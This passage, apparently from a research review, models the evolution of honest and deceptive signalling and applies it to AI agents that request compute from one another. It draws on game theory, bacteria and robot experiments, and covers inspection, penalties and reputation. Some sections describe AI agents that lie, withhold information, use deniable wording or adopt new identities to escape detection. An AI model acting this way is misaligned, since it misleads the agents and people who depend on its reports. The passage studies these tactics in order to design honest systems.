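In the last case, holders treat unfamiliar wording as a warning. Liars then have to use the standard wording, and holders should stop trusting that wording once more than half of the requests that use it are false, so the success of lying again depends on how common it is. But an honest asker with an unusual need may have to describe it in unfamiliar words, and the holder will refuse the request.

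A memory organised by situation would also work. A holder could distrust any request, however phrased, from an agent that stands to gain much more than the holder does, much as capuchins discount alarms near food. Another solution is to remember individual senders. Cunha and Griesser (2021) found in *Who do you trust?* that Siberian jays respond more strongly to warnings from former group members than to those from neighbours or strangers.

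Receivers that spot small differences are not necessarily safer. Nature Asia (2025) describes an experiment with 3D-printed imitations of wasps in which birds noticed subtle flaws, while other predators were easier to fool. Noticing small differences protects a receiver from crude copies, but a receiver that treats every difference as important will fail to connect a reworded lie with the last one. A holder needs to notice the differences that distinguish true claims from false ones and ignore the rest. It can learn which differences matter only if it later finds out which claims were false. Unlike a predator, which finds out as soon as it bites, a holder may never learn whether the asker needed the compute.

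### How far false requests should spread

This view predicts that false signals will spread while they are rare and level off when they make up a share C/(B + C) of the signals that receivers group together, where C is what a receiver loses by rejecting a true signal and B is what it gains by rejecting a false one. Raising C should therefore produce more deception, even if what senders give up to signal and the penalties for lying stay the same. If C is high enough, every potential deceiver should deceive.

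The prediction about memory is what distinguishes this view from the mixture, which treats all requests as one signal. Suppose that holders have already met some lies and refuse any request that they connect with one of them. If they make that connection for a share ℓ of reworded lies, a liar gains 0.325 in the remaining cases and always loses the signal cost of 0.1. Lying pays when

(1 − ℓ) × 0.325 > 0.1

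which means that ℓ must be below about 0.69. If holders connect half of all reworded lies, a lie still brings 0.0625 on average, and lying should spread through all the askers that are not in need, well past the 43 per cent in the mixture. If they connect four in five, a lie loses 0.035 on average and rewording no longer helps. These figures hold ℓ constant. If holders are evolving too, those that make the connection more often will leave more copies, and lying should fall back as they spread.

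## The view that shared interests decide the matter

The explanations so far assume a conflict of interest and attribute honesty to something that deters lying, such as a charge, a penalty or a wary receiver. On another view, signals are honest to the extent that sender and receiver want the same outcome, and the cost of sending them is secondary. If so, a developer who wants honest agents should start with what each agent gains from the others' success, and consider charges and penalties afterwards.

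### A measure of common interest

In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) tested this idea on games in which the sender loses nothing by signalling. The world is in one of three equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of three messages, and the receiver sees only the message and chooses one of three acts. Each player ranks the three acts from best to worst in each state.

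Their measure, C, is the share of pairs of acts that both players rank in the same order. Three acts form three pairs, so three states give nine pairs. If the players agree about five of them, C is 5/9, or about 0.56. C is 1 when the rankings match in every state and 0 when the receiver's ranking is always the reverse of the sender's.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez drew 1,500 games at random for each of the ten possible values of C. They searched by computer for Nash equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They counted a game as supporting communication if it had at least one equilibrium where the receiver's acts varied with the state of the world. The receiver can learn about the state only from the messages, so its acts can vary with the state only if the messages carry information and the receiver uses it.

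The share of games that supported communication rose steadily with C, from a small minority at low values. Even at C = 1, some games did not support it, because a single act was best in every state and the receiver had nothing to learn.

More surprisingly, a few games supported communication at C = 0. The table shows one that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed, with the sender's payoff first in each cell.

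| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose that the sender always sends message A in state 1 and message B in state 3, and sends each half the time in state 2. The receiver answers A with act 1, and answers B with act 2 two-thirds of the time and with act 3 otherwise. In state 1, the receiver would prefer act 3, which brings it 6 instead of 5. But one A message in three comes from state 2, where act 3 brings it nothing. After an A, act 3 would therefore bring the receiver 4 on average, while act 1 brings it 4.67, so the sender's vagueness stops the receiver from exploiting what it learns.

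At this equilibrium, the receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. The equilibrium is fragile because the receiver would lose nothing by always choosing act 1. The players' interests also overlap more than C indicates, because in state 1 both get nearly as much from act 1 as from the act each prefers. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found similar cases with a stricter measure that accounts for this, but they do not claim that communication can survive when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

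Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, tested whether populations would reach such equilibria by running the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations in each of 15,000 games. As C rose, the share of runs that ended with communication increased almost exactly in line with the share of games that had a suitable equilibrium (the correlation was 0.999). At C = 0, no run settled at an informative equilibrium. In at most 2 per cent of runs, information kept flowing because senders and receivers took turns exploiting each other's latest strategy, often in a repeating cycle. These cases disappeared when the simulation included mutation.

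C is a good guide to whether free signals carry information in randomly drawn games, but a poor guide to lying in the compute game. In that game, asker and holder agree about giving only when the asker is in need, so C equals the base rate of need, 0.3. It stays at 0.3 for any relatedness between 0.39 and 0.70, because it depends only on which act each agent prefers, not on how strongly. Free requests would also carry no information anywhere in that range, since askers want the compute whether or not they are in need and would all send whichever message worked better.

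### Bacteria that stopped signalling

*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (Popat, Pollitt and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that varied common interest in populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release a signal molecule and respond to it by releasing enzymes. In this experiment, the enzymes digested a protein that the bacteria needed for growth. Each cell used its own resources to make signals and enzymes, but its neighbours shared the food.

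The experimenters divided each population among ten tubes. They started every tube with one, two or ten colonies, depending on the treatment, and let the bacteria grow for 24 hours. They then mixed the bacteria from all ten tubes and picked colonies at random to start the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more descendants. Each treatment had five populations, which went through 20 rounds, or about 120 generations.

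A tube started from one colony contains only close copies of one cell. If that cell has stopped making enzymes, the whole tube grows poorly. In a tube started from ten colonies, such a mutant can live on its neighbours' enzymes.

| Colonies per tube | Relatedness | Signal production compared with the ancestor | Enzyme production compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Higher | Higher |
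| 2 | Intermediate | No clear change | No clear change |
| 10 | Low | Lower | Lower |

It matters that the changes went in opposite directions, because low-relatedness populations were also effectively larger, which makes selection more efficient. If signalling had been a disadvantage in every treatment, it would have declined in all of them, fastest at low relatedness. Instead, it increased among close relatives.

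The bacteria did not evolve the form of deception that an earlier model had predicted. At intermediate relatedness, some cells should have signalled more while making fewer enzymes themselves, coercing their neighbours into making more. Popat and colleagues showed that a strain could benefit from such coercion. A mutant that neither signalled nor made enzymes outgrew normal cells, and its advantage increased when the researchers added synthetic signal in place of the extra signal a coercive strain would produce. But in populations that evolved at low relatedness, cells both signalled less and responded less.

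Popat and colleagues suggest that the cell's machinery explains this. Taking up the signal makes a cell produce more of it, so a mutation that weakens the response tends to weaken the signal too. A program may have no such link between what it claims and what it contributes. The absence of coercion in these bacteria is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would not evolve it.

Another treatment shows that common interest is not enough by itself to maintain signalling. The experimenters kept relatedness high but added so much synthetic signal to the tubes that its concentration no longer indicated how many cells were present. These populations evolved to produce less signal of their own, because selection does little to maintain an uninformative signal, even among close relatives.

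### Robots that lit up away from the food

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reports that deceptive signals evolved in simulated groups of ten robots searching a three-metre square arena. A food source and a poison source both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each could also switch on a blue light, visible to the others, without penalty. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

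A small neural network with 30 inherited connections steered each robot and controlled its light. Every population contained 100 groups and evolved for 500 generations, starting from random networks. The groups consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation came from either the best fifth of all robots or the best fifth of groups. The experimenters ran 20 populations under each combination of group type and selection method, and compared them with populations whose blue lights they had disabled.

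| Group members | Selection | Signals that evolved | Effect of blue lights on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Informative | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Informative | Better |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Informative | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Deceptive | Worse |

Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when their reproduction depended on the whole group's score, so relatedness was only one way to give the robots a common interest. A developer could do the same for AI agents by copying every member of the best teams, whatever each member contributed.

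However, robots with common interests did not always evolve the best signals. When the robots were clones and were selected as groups, 12 populations evolved to light up near the food and eight near the poison. Robots that marked the food scored about 260 points on average, compared with 197 for those that marked the poison. No population switched from one signal to the other during the last 200 generations, because a change by senders or receivers alone would have ruined communication.

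Among unrelated robots selected individually, all 20 populations tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, more blue light came from there, and robots evolved to follow it. A robot could then reduce the crowd at the food by shining elsewhere. Attraction to the light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if receivers were slowly adapting to the deception.

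### Robots that went dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this conflict more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, selected the best fifth of individuals in each of 500 generations, and repeated the experiment in 20 populations. For comparison, they ran populations in which every robot had to flash at random.

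To measure what the light revealed, they divided each robot's field of view into quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. If the food lies in the quarter of rank q for a share p_q of the time, the information in the light is

I = 1 − H/ln 4, where H = −Σ p_q ln p_q

H is the uncertainty about where the food is. I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank. If the food were in the bluest quarter half the time and equally likely to be in each of the other three the rest of the time, I would be about 0.10.

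In the populations that could control their lights, the value of I rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, because robots were getting better at finding the food and their random flashes revealed its location. The value then fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. At first they lit up half the time wherever they were, but by the end they did so only about 12 per cent of the time near the food.

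Some robots continued to light up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never did so, but 11.2 per cent lit up for more than half the time they were there. Robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by the strength of selection. Shining near the food is harmful only if it attracts competitors. As robots hid the food better, the light became less informative, and others paid less attention to it. A robot that still lit up then lost very little, so selection barely removed such robots while mutation kept producing more. Across generations, selection against shining near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light. But the correlation was weak, averaging 0.13, and was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

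They also tested the role of mutation by making it a hundred times rarer after generation 250. The robots then shone a third less often near the food, about 8 per cent of the time. But the light remained as informative as before, because more robots now stayed at the food. A group can therefore reveal information by where its members gather, even when each member signals less.

The result resembles the compute game's mixture of honesty and lying, except that the robots that lit up near the food did slightly worse than the others. The difference was too small for selection to eliminate them.

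### Is silence deceptive?

A robot that shines its blue light far from the food sends a false signal if other robots have come to associate blue light with food. Under the functional account of Shea and colleagues, a robot that turns its light off at the food withholds information but doesn't deceive. Darkness would become deceptive only if other robots treated it as a sign that there was no food, and the experiments measured only how robots responded to light.

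Designers need different remedies for omissions and false statements. Suppose an agent finds a cheap source of compute and omits it from a report that other agents read. Every sentence in the report may be true, so a penalty for false statements does nothing. If agents have to list every source they know of, and readers rely on the list being complete, the omission becomes a false signal and the penalty can apply.

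Withholding information may also outlast lying. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, modelled plants that could warn their neighbours of insect attacks. False alarms could spread for a time because they made rivals waste resources on defence, but the rivals then evolved to ignore alarms. Hiding the chemical traces of a real attack could be stable, provided that hiding them harmed the plant less than the information would have helped its neighbours. Receivers can protect themselves from false signals by ignoring them, but they have no such defence against missing information.

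AI agents that compete with the readers of their messages may lie only briefly before their messages become uninformative. An experimenter who counted false statements would mistake the decline in lying for greater honesty.

### Robots with five degrees of relatedness

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, studied levels of relatedness between those of clones and strangers. Each population had 100 groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food. The experimenters mixed clones and outsiders to give the groups an average relatedness of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1. A group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, has a relatedness of 0.75. They ran 30 populations at each level for 500 generations and always selected the best fifth of individuals.

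They measured reliability by almost the same index as before, leaving out moments when a robot could see no blue light. Reliability increased with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). When the experimenters made robots blind to blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, which suggests that communication caused the difference.

Unrelated robots that could see the light performed worse than unrelated robots that could not, and their signals were less reliable. The robots that could not see the light gained nothing by hiding the food, so their lights continued to indicate its location, although no other robot could use the information.

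The amount of light the robots emitted was a poor guide to their honesty. It did not vary significantly with relatedness, and more frequent signalling went with better performance among clones but worse performance among unrelated robots. Counting the messages that agents exchange could easily mislead an experimenter about their honesty in the same way.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a small deduction for using the light, equal to 4 per cent of what a robot earned at the food in the same time. Relatedness, reliability and performance were associated in much the same way as before. This supports the claim that common interest can matter more than signal cost. But the deduction was small and applied equally to true and false signals, so the experiment does not rule out an effect from a larger deduction or a penalty for lying.

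### Why relatedness increases lying in the compute game

In the hybrid equilibrium, greater relatedness increases lying among agents that ask one another for compute, whereas the robot experiments suggest that it should reduce lying. The table keeps the signal cost at 0.1 and changes only k.

| Relatedness, k | Share of requests that must be true | Askers not in need that ask | Requests that holders grant |
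|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | The holder never gives | 0% | None sent |
| 0.40 | 94% | 3% | 28% |
| 0.45 | 69% | 19% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 34% | 83% | 33% |
| 0.60 | The holder gives without being asked | 0% | None sent |

A holder tolerates more lying when it is more closely related to askers, because it cares more about their welfare. At a relatedness of 0.40, it gains only 0.01 by giving to an asker in need and loses 0.15 by giving to a liar. At 0.55, the gain rises to 0.145 and the loss falls to 0.075. As relatedness rises, lying increases to the new limit of what the holder will tolerate.

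Greater relatedness reduces the incentive to lie, because the liar shares more of the holder's loss. As relatedness (k) rises from 0.40 to 0.55, a liar's gain from being believed falls from 0.36 to about 0.31. But holders offset this by granting more requests, as they do when the signal cost rises.

Lying disappears at both ends of the table. Below a relatedness of about 0.39, holders would refuse even an asker they knew was in need. Above about 0.56, need is common enough for holders to give to everyone, so asking is pointless. The holder's and asker's interests still differ at that point, since the holder would refuse an asker that is not in need if it could identify one. The holder wants to give whether or not the asker is in need only when relatedness is above 0.70.

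The robots differ from the compute game in who makes the sacrifice. A robot that shines its light at the food risks its own place there, while a robot that follows the light benefits. Relatedness makes the sender more likely to take that risk. In the compute game, the receiver makes the sacrifice, so relatedness also makes the receiver easier to exploit.

Mitri and colleagues describe a similar contrast in animals. Barn swallow chicks, whose begging takes food from their nest-mates, beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods. Ground squirrels, whose alarm calls help their neighbours, are more likely to call among relatives. The swallow result does not contradict the compute game, because the relatedness that matters for the swallows is between chicks competing for food, whereas k is the relatedness between the asker and the holder.

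A developer could separate the two effects by choosing how much of the partner's score to add to each agent's own. Making agents care more about those they might deceive can protect honesty, but making the potential victims more generous can lead to more lying. For example, suppose a request reduces the asker's payoff by 0.2 and both agents start with a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff. In the hybrid equilibrium, 43 per cent of askers not in need lie. Raising only the holder's weight to 0.55 increases this to 83 per cent. If only the asker's weight rises, to 0.9, a lie gains the asker 0.185, less than the 0.2 lost by asking, so honest requests become stable.

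### Relatives that compete with each other

Relatedness creates a common interest only if relatives do not compete for the same places. In the model by Scott and colleagues, plants on a patch are more closely related when fewer of them disperse to other patches. But a neighbour that survives because of a warning is then more likely to displace another relative. The two effects cancel, so plants do not evolve to warn one another. Honest warnings can evolve if plants direct them specifically to relatives, or if plants are more closely related to those they warn than to their competitors.

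The experiments with bacteria and robots did not have this problem. The bacteria from all ten tubes competed for places in the next round, and the robots competed with the whole population, so a successful group could leave more descendants than others.

A developer can easily remove that advantage without meaning to. Suppose there are 100 teams of ten agents, each containing several copies of the same program. If the developer keeps the best 200 agents overall, a program whose copies help one another can fill more than its team's share of places. If the developer instead keeps the best two from every team, no team can gain places by doing well. Helping a copy then mostly moves it ahead of teammates, some of which are copies too. Relatedness within teams is the same in both cases, but it should favour honest signals much more strongly in the first.

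## The view that receivers keep senders honest by checking and punishing

A penalty deters liars only if somebody catches them. A platform may catch liars at a steady rate, but when receivers check for themselves, how often they do it depends on what they gain from checking.

Receivers can put liars at a disadvantage by verifying claims before acting on them, remembering which senders misled them, refusing to deal with those senders again, or punishing them. Each of these defences uses somebody's resources, and selection removes receivers that put more into their defences than they get back. How much honesty receivers can enforce therefore depends on whose resources are used.

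### A holder that decides whether to check

Suppose that requests in the compute game are free and that a holder can spend 0.02 to find out whether an asker is really in need, for example by reading its usage log. Granting a false request costs the holder 0.10. If a share s of requests are false, a check saves the holder 0.10 × s on average, so checking beats trusting only when

0.10 × s > 0.02

which means that more than 20 per cent of requests must be false. Below that level, holders that trust every request do better than holders that check, so checking declines and lying spreads until checks are worth making again. The two sides balance when one request in five is false. Askers in need make up 30 per cent of the population and all of them ask, so the false requests come from another 7.5 per cent. That is about 11 per cent of the askers that are not in need.

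This is a form of the inspection game, the standard model of the contest between offenders and those who police them. Its central result, given in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), is that the only equilibrium contains both offences and inspections. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain that the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal, while the inspection rate equals the gain from crime divided by the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections but doesn't change the crime rate.

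The same happens in the compute game. Suppose that a liar the holder catches gets no compute and also loses f. If holders check a share q of requests, lying breaks even when (1 − q) × 0.325 = q × f, which gives

q = 0.325 / (0.325 + f)

| Cost of a check | Penalty, f | Requests that are false | Askers not in need that lie | Requests that holders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.325 | 20% | 11% | 50% |
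| 0.02 | 0.65 | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.02 | 3.25 | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.04 | 0.65 | 40% | 29% | 33% |

Making the penalty ten times as harsh cuts checking from 50 to 9 per cent but does not change how often askers lie. Halving the payoff a holder loses by checking cuts lying by more than half. Some penalty is still needed, because an asker that loses nothing when caught may as well lie. If a check lowers the holder's payoff by more than 0.05, the holder should never check, because either trusting everyone or refusing everyone does better.

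These figures assume that the holder does not share the liar's loss, as when two unrelated agents earn joint credit for a project and the penalty comes out of the liar's own score. If the holder is related to the asker, a harsher penalty can increase lying, because the holder counts half the penalty against itself. With a penalty of 0.1, catching a liar would be worth only 0.05 to the holder, which would check only when more than 40 per cent of requests were false. Lying would rise from 11 to 29 per cent.

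Holders still do better with self-interested checking than with the mixture of lying and trust described earlier, which left them worse off than if nobody ever asked. With checking, they gain about 0.023 per meeting, out of the 0.03 that complete honesty would bring. Checking also works better than a fixed fee when the stakes are higher. If the asker's possible losses and the holder's loss from giving all doubled, the holder would lose 0.20 to each lie, so holders would check until only one request in ten was false.

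### Cycles and chance

Under the replicator dynamics, populations circle around this balance without settling, and the average crime rate over a cycle still doesn't depend on the penalty. Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that chance changes this. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting. Each run continued until everyone in each group behaved alike.

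Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very large, because the cycle then passes through periods with hardly any criminals, and chance can remove the last of them. More surprisingly, crime also died out when the penalty barely exceeded the gain from crime. In that case the cycle passes close to a state where every inspector inspects, and once chance has removed the inspectors who don't, crime can't last. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties between these two extremes.

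This is weaker support for harsh penalties among AI agents than it seems, because the simulation never reintroduces a behaviour that has died out, whereas a developer who keeps generating new prompts will keep generating some that make agents lie. The effect of large penalties also depends partly on the copying rule, which divides every chance of switching by the largest possible gain from a switch. Raising the penalty therefore makes inspectors switch behaviour more slowly.

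A different result may matter more. When inspectors were very few compared with citizens, the penalty had no effect on the outcome, which depended on how much crime there was at the start. If there was too little crime to make inspecting worthwhile, inspecting died out and criminals then took over. A few holders that serve many mostly honest askers could lose the ability to check in the same way.

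### Getting someone else to pay

The 11 per cent limit no longer applies if a platform checks requests automatically, because the platform keeps checking even when lies become rare. If it checks half of all requests before the holder gives anything, any penalty above 0.325 makes lying a losing strategy, and lying should fall towards zero. The penalty again affects the rate of lying because the rate of checking no longer depends on the penalty.

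Holders could cover this from their own payoffs. When everyone is honest, 30 per cent of meetings involve a request, so checking half of those requests would reduce holders' average payoff by 0.003 per meeting, to 0.027. That is still more than they get by deciding for themselves when to check. But each holder would do even better if only the others contributed. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which arises because punishing offenders helps everyone, including those who leave the punishing to others. *A double-edged sword* (2015) examines it in an inspection game that includes ordinary people who neither commit crimes nor help to stop them. A mix of punisher types handled the problem better than a single type but did not eliminate crime.

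Another solution is to let the holder keep the fine. The holder then gains 0.10 plus the fine for catching a liar, so a larger fine does reduce lying. With a fine of 0.3, checking is worthwhile once 5 per cent of requests are false, and only about 2 per cent of askers who are not in need would lie. But the holder would also gain by accusing honest askers, so someone else would need to be able to confirm its findings.

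Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated punishment that rewards the punisher. Their 3,000 agents belonged to three castes that differed in strength, and 85 per cent began as liars. Each agent signalled a caste, which might not be its own. Agents remembered nothing about one another. When two met, each read the other's signal and then fought or fled. The stronger caste won any fight, and winners punished liars by taking more from them. A low-caste winner took 25 per cent of an honest loser's resources and 50 per cent of a liar's, while a high-caste winner took 75 and 100 per cent. When an agent ran out of resources, its replacement copied the richer of two random members of its caste.

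After two million encounters, lying had vanished from the middle caste and almost vanished from the other two. When Clark and Kimbrough halved all the main settings, it still vanished from the middle caste, but about a third of high-caste agents went on lying. These liars pretended to be weaker than they were, which draws weaker opponents into losing fights. The liars held three to four times the resources of honest high-caste agents. A high-caste agent loses only to its own caste, so high-caste liars were probably punished less often than other liars. A rule that punishes every lie equally may likewise do little to deter an agent strong enough to avoid being caught.

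When all the settings were a tenth of their original values, lying in the highest caste did not change. Clark and Kimbrough interpret this as the effect of light punishment. But an average of only one high-caste agent died per run, compared with more than 10,000 under the original settings. That left almost no selection, so the result is weak evidence about whether light penalties work.

### Policing a shared pool of knowledge

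*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of organising the police in a public goods game. Each population had 100 agents, which played in groups of five. An agent could contribute 1 to a pool, play without contributing, or stay out and receive 0.3. The game tripled the pool, which stands for shared knowledge, and divided it equally among everyone who played, whether or not they had contributed.

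Defectors openly contributed nothing. Deceivers also contributed nothing but posed as contributors, so ordinary punishers left them alone. Keeping up the disguise reduced a deceiver's payoff more when it had more agents to fool, and less when it was a skilled communicator or when defectors were rare and trust was high. Only interrogators could expose deceivers, and each agent they questioned reduced their own payoff by 0.5.

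Pool-punishers contributed a fixed 0.7 to central enforcement, whether or not there was anyone to punish. Peer-punishers lost 0.7 for each defector they punished. A tax of 0.5 on ordinary cooperators helped to support both kinds of punisher.

Sarkadi and colleagues ran each of six games 1,000 times at each of two strengths of imitation. Every run began with only defectors and lasted for 100,000 plays of the game, during which agents copied strategies that earned more and occasionally tried one at random. At the greater strength, agents always adopted the better of the two strategies they compared. In the table, "cooperating" includes the police, and the remaining agents stayed out.

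| Game | Police | Cooperating, weaker imitation | Cooperating, strongest imitation | Defecting or deceiving, strongest imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deceivers) | Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | 19.3% | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | 18.7% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| 4 | Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | 20.2% | 20.3% | 59.9% |
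| 5 | Agents that were both pool-punishers and interrogators | 13.9% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| 6 | Agents that were both peer-punishers and interrogators | 27.8% | 77.0% | 15.9% |

Deceivers broke a system that had controlled defectors almost perfectly. Adding separate interrogators reduced deception somewhat, but defectors became more common. In game 3, for instance, deceivers fell from about 29 to 21 per cent of the population while defectors rose from 32 to 38 per cent. Cooperation recovered only when imitation was strongest and the same agents both interrogated and punished, case by case. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised policing works if agents quickly learn to identify and punish deceivers.

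The payoffs suggest a more specific reason. Peer-punishers lose nothing from their payoffs when there are no defectors, whereas central enforcement always carries a fixed deduction. The agents that succeeded in game 6 also questioned only ordinary cooperators and deceivers, never one another. As they spread to 74 per cent of the population and ordinary cooperators fell to about 3 per cent, they had fewer agents to question, so policing reduced their payoffs less. But they relied on being able to recognise one another with no loss of payoff, and a deceiver that could pose as one of them might well have escaped.

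The success is also fragile. It occurred in one of the ten conditions that included deceivers, and results in that condition varied widely between runs. The strength of imitation made almost no difference in the other games, so it is unclear why it mattered so much in this one. When Sarkadi and colleagues gave deceivers nearly perfect communication skills, deception became evolutionarily stable even with these police.

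Raising the penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever interrogators were present. This is consistent with the inspection game, because interrogators in these simulations earned nothing extra by catching a deceiver and drew some of their income from a tax, so they had no reason to check less when deceivers became rare. The penalty raised total cooperation only when the same agents handled both offences, and under central enforcement it had to exceed 800, compared with contributions of 1.

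### Memory and the threat of refusal

A holder that meets the same asker again can punish a lie by refusing later requests, with no direct loss to itself. An honest asker gains 0.3 × 0.725, or about 0.22, from each meeting with a holder that trusts it. A lie gains the asker 0.325. If the holder discovers every lie and never gives to that asker again, lying doesn't benefit an asker that expects at least 1.5 further meetings. If the holder discovers one lie in ten, the threshold rises to about 15 meetings.

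Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, show that memory can keep senders honest even if the receiver never learns whether any particular request was true. They analyse the Sidney game with a receiver that remembers only how often a sender asks, and stops giving if the sender exceeds a limit. Suppose the receiver accepts requests in up to 30 per cent of meetings, which is exactly how often the sender is in need. A sender that uses one of those requests when it has no need gains 0.325 but gives up a later request worth 0.725, so the lie leaves it 0.40 worse off, even though requests are free and nobody checks them.

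Honesty is only one of the possible outcomes. With a limit of 40 per cent, an asker does best to make every true request and to lie in 14 per cent of the meetings where it has no need, and the holder still does better to tolerate this than to refuse everyone. In the compute game, any limit up to 60 per cent can be stable. At 60 per cent, askers lie in 43 per cent of the meetings where they have no need, the same rate as in the hybrid equilibrium. Rich and Zollman identify equilibria but don't show which one a population would reach.

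This defence punishes some honest askers for being unlucky. With a limit of 40 per cent, a holder that reviewed an asker's record after ten meetings would wrongly cut off about 15 per cent of honest askers, because they happened to be in need more than four times. After 100 meetings, it would cut off only about 1 per cent. So a record of requests is much more useful in long relationships than in short ones.

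By refusing, the holder also loses the 0.03 per meeting that an honest partner is worth to it. A liar can therefore propose a fresh start that benefits both of them. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study this problem for an informed adviser and a decision-maker who face a series of unrelated decisions. The threat of future punishment can give the decision-maker its best possible outcome, but if the two can renegotiate, the decision-maker can't get close to that outcome. Agents that apply a fixed blacklist avoid the problem because they can't be talked into forgiving a liar. A holder also has less reason to forgive when it has plenty of other askers to choose from.

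### Reputation and anonymous senders

If receivers share what they know, a sender that lies to one of them can lose its dealings with all of them. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) calls direct retaliation "partner-control" and the avoidance of unreliable senders "partner-choice". Animals such as ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore or ostracise individuals that often send unreliable signals. People also gossip, which spreads reputations much faster than direct observation.

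But a report that an agent lied is itself a signal and may be false. An asker competing for compute could falsely accuse its rivals of lying. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip, although people often use gossip to mislead. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* found that cooperation collapsed when agents could misrepresent reputations. Reputation therefore helps only if something else keeps the reports honest, such as a log that the platform writes and agents cannot alter.

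Liars can also protect their reputations through careful wording. Marsili describes how speakers make a message deniable. For example, a driver might hint at a bribe by wondering aloud whether a police officer could settle a ticket without the paperwork. Similarly, an agent that writes "my allocation may not last" has made a claim that is hard for a holder to prove false. Hedged claims persuade less, though, so holders could give them less weight.

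The simplest way to escape a reputation is to get a new name. Holders can respond by refusing a newcomer's requests for its first two meetings. An asker then loses about 0.44 on average, more than it gains from a lie. But honest newcomers lose just as much, so when new names are easy to get, honest senders again lose something on signals that would otherwise involve no loss. Copying creates a similar problem if each new copy of an agent starts with a clean record. A liar's bad reputation then does not harm its later copies, and selection acts on the whole line of copies.

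*Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) describes a simulation in which agents could not recognise one another. Fifty agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a player who defected against a cooperator received 5. Agents remembered their last three opponents' moves but not who had made them. Deceivers altered these memories before a game, either by scrambling them or by changing defections into cooperation. This reduced the deceiver's payoff by a fixed amount, whether or not it helped.

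When deceiving had no cost, defectors took over in about 2,600 generations if deceivers scrambled memories and about 500 if they falsified them. Scramblers became rare at a small cost and could not persist at costs above about 0.2. Falsifiers could still establish themselves until the cost reached about 0.9. Even a few deceivers did lasting damage by driving out cooperators. This helped defectors that didn't deceive, which then outcompeted the deceivers because they avoided the cost of deceiving.

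The result supports the view that lying depends on what liars lose. It cannot show that receivers can impose that loss, because these victims could not detect a deception, identify the deceiver or punish it. Kopp and colleagues suggest penalties as one way to increase the loss, but in an anonymous population, penalties work only if someone catches the liar immediately.

### When repetition and names should matter

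On this view, repeated dealings reduce lying only if receivers can tell senders apart, and names help only if the sender will meet the same receiver again or receivers share reliable records. The table shows this view's prediction for free requests in the compute game.

| | One-off dealings | Repeated dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous askers | Without checks, requests carry no information. With checks at 0.02 and a penalty, about 11% of askers not in need lie. | The same, because holders cannot connect a lie with later requests. |
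| Identifiable askers | The same, unless holders share reliable records. | Lying can fall to zero without checks if holders limit how often each asker may ask. |

If signal costs alone kept signals honest, neither names nor repetition would make any difference. The benefit of repetition should also shrink as the end of a relationship approaches. If holders discover every lie and both sides know which meeting will be their last, lying is worthwhile in that meeting because the holder has no later chance to punish it. If holders then evolve to refuse requests in the last meeting, lying becomes worthwhile in the one before it, and so on back towards the first. Honesty should therefore last longer when agents cannot predict which meeting will be their last.

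## Whether the theory holds for language-model agents

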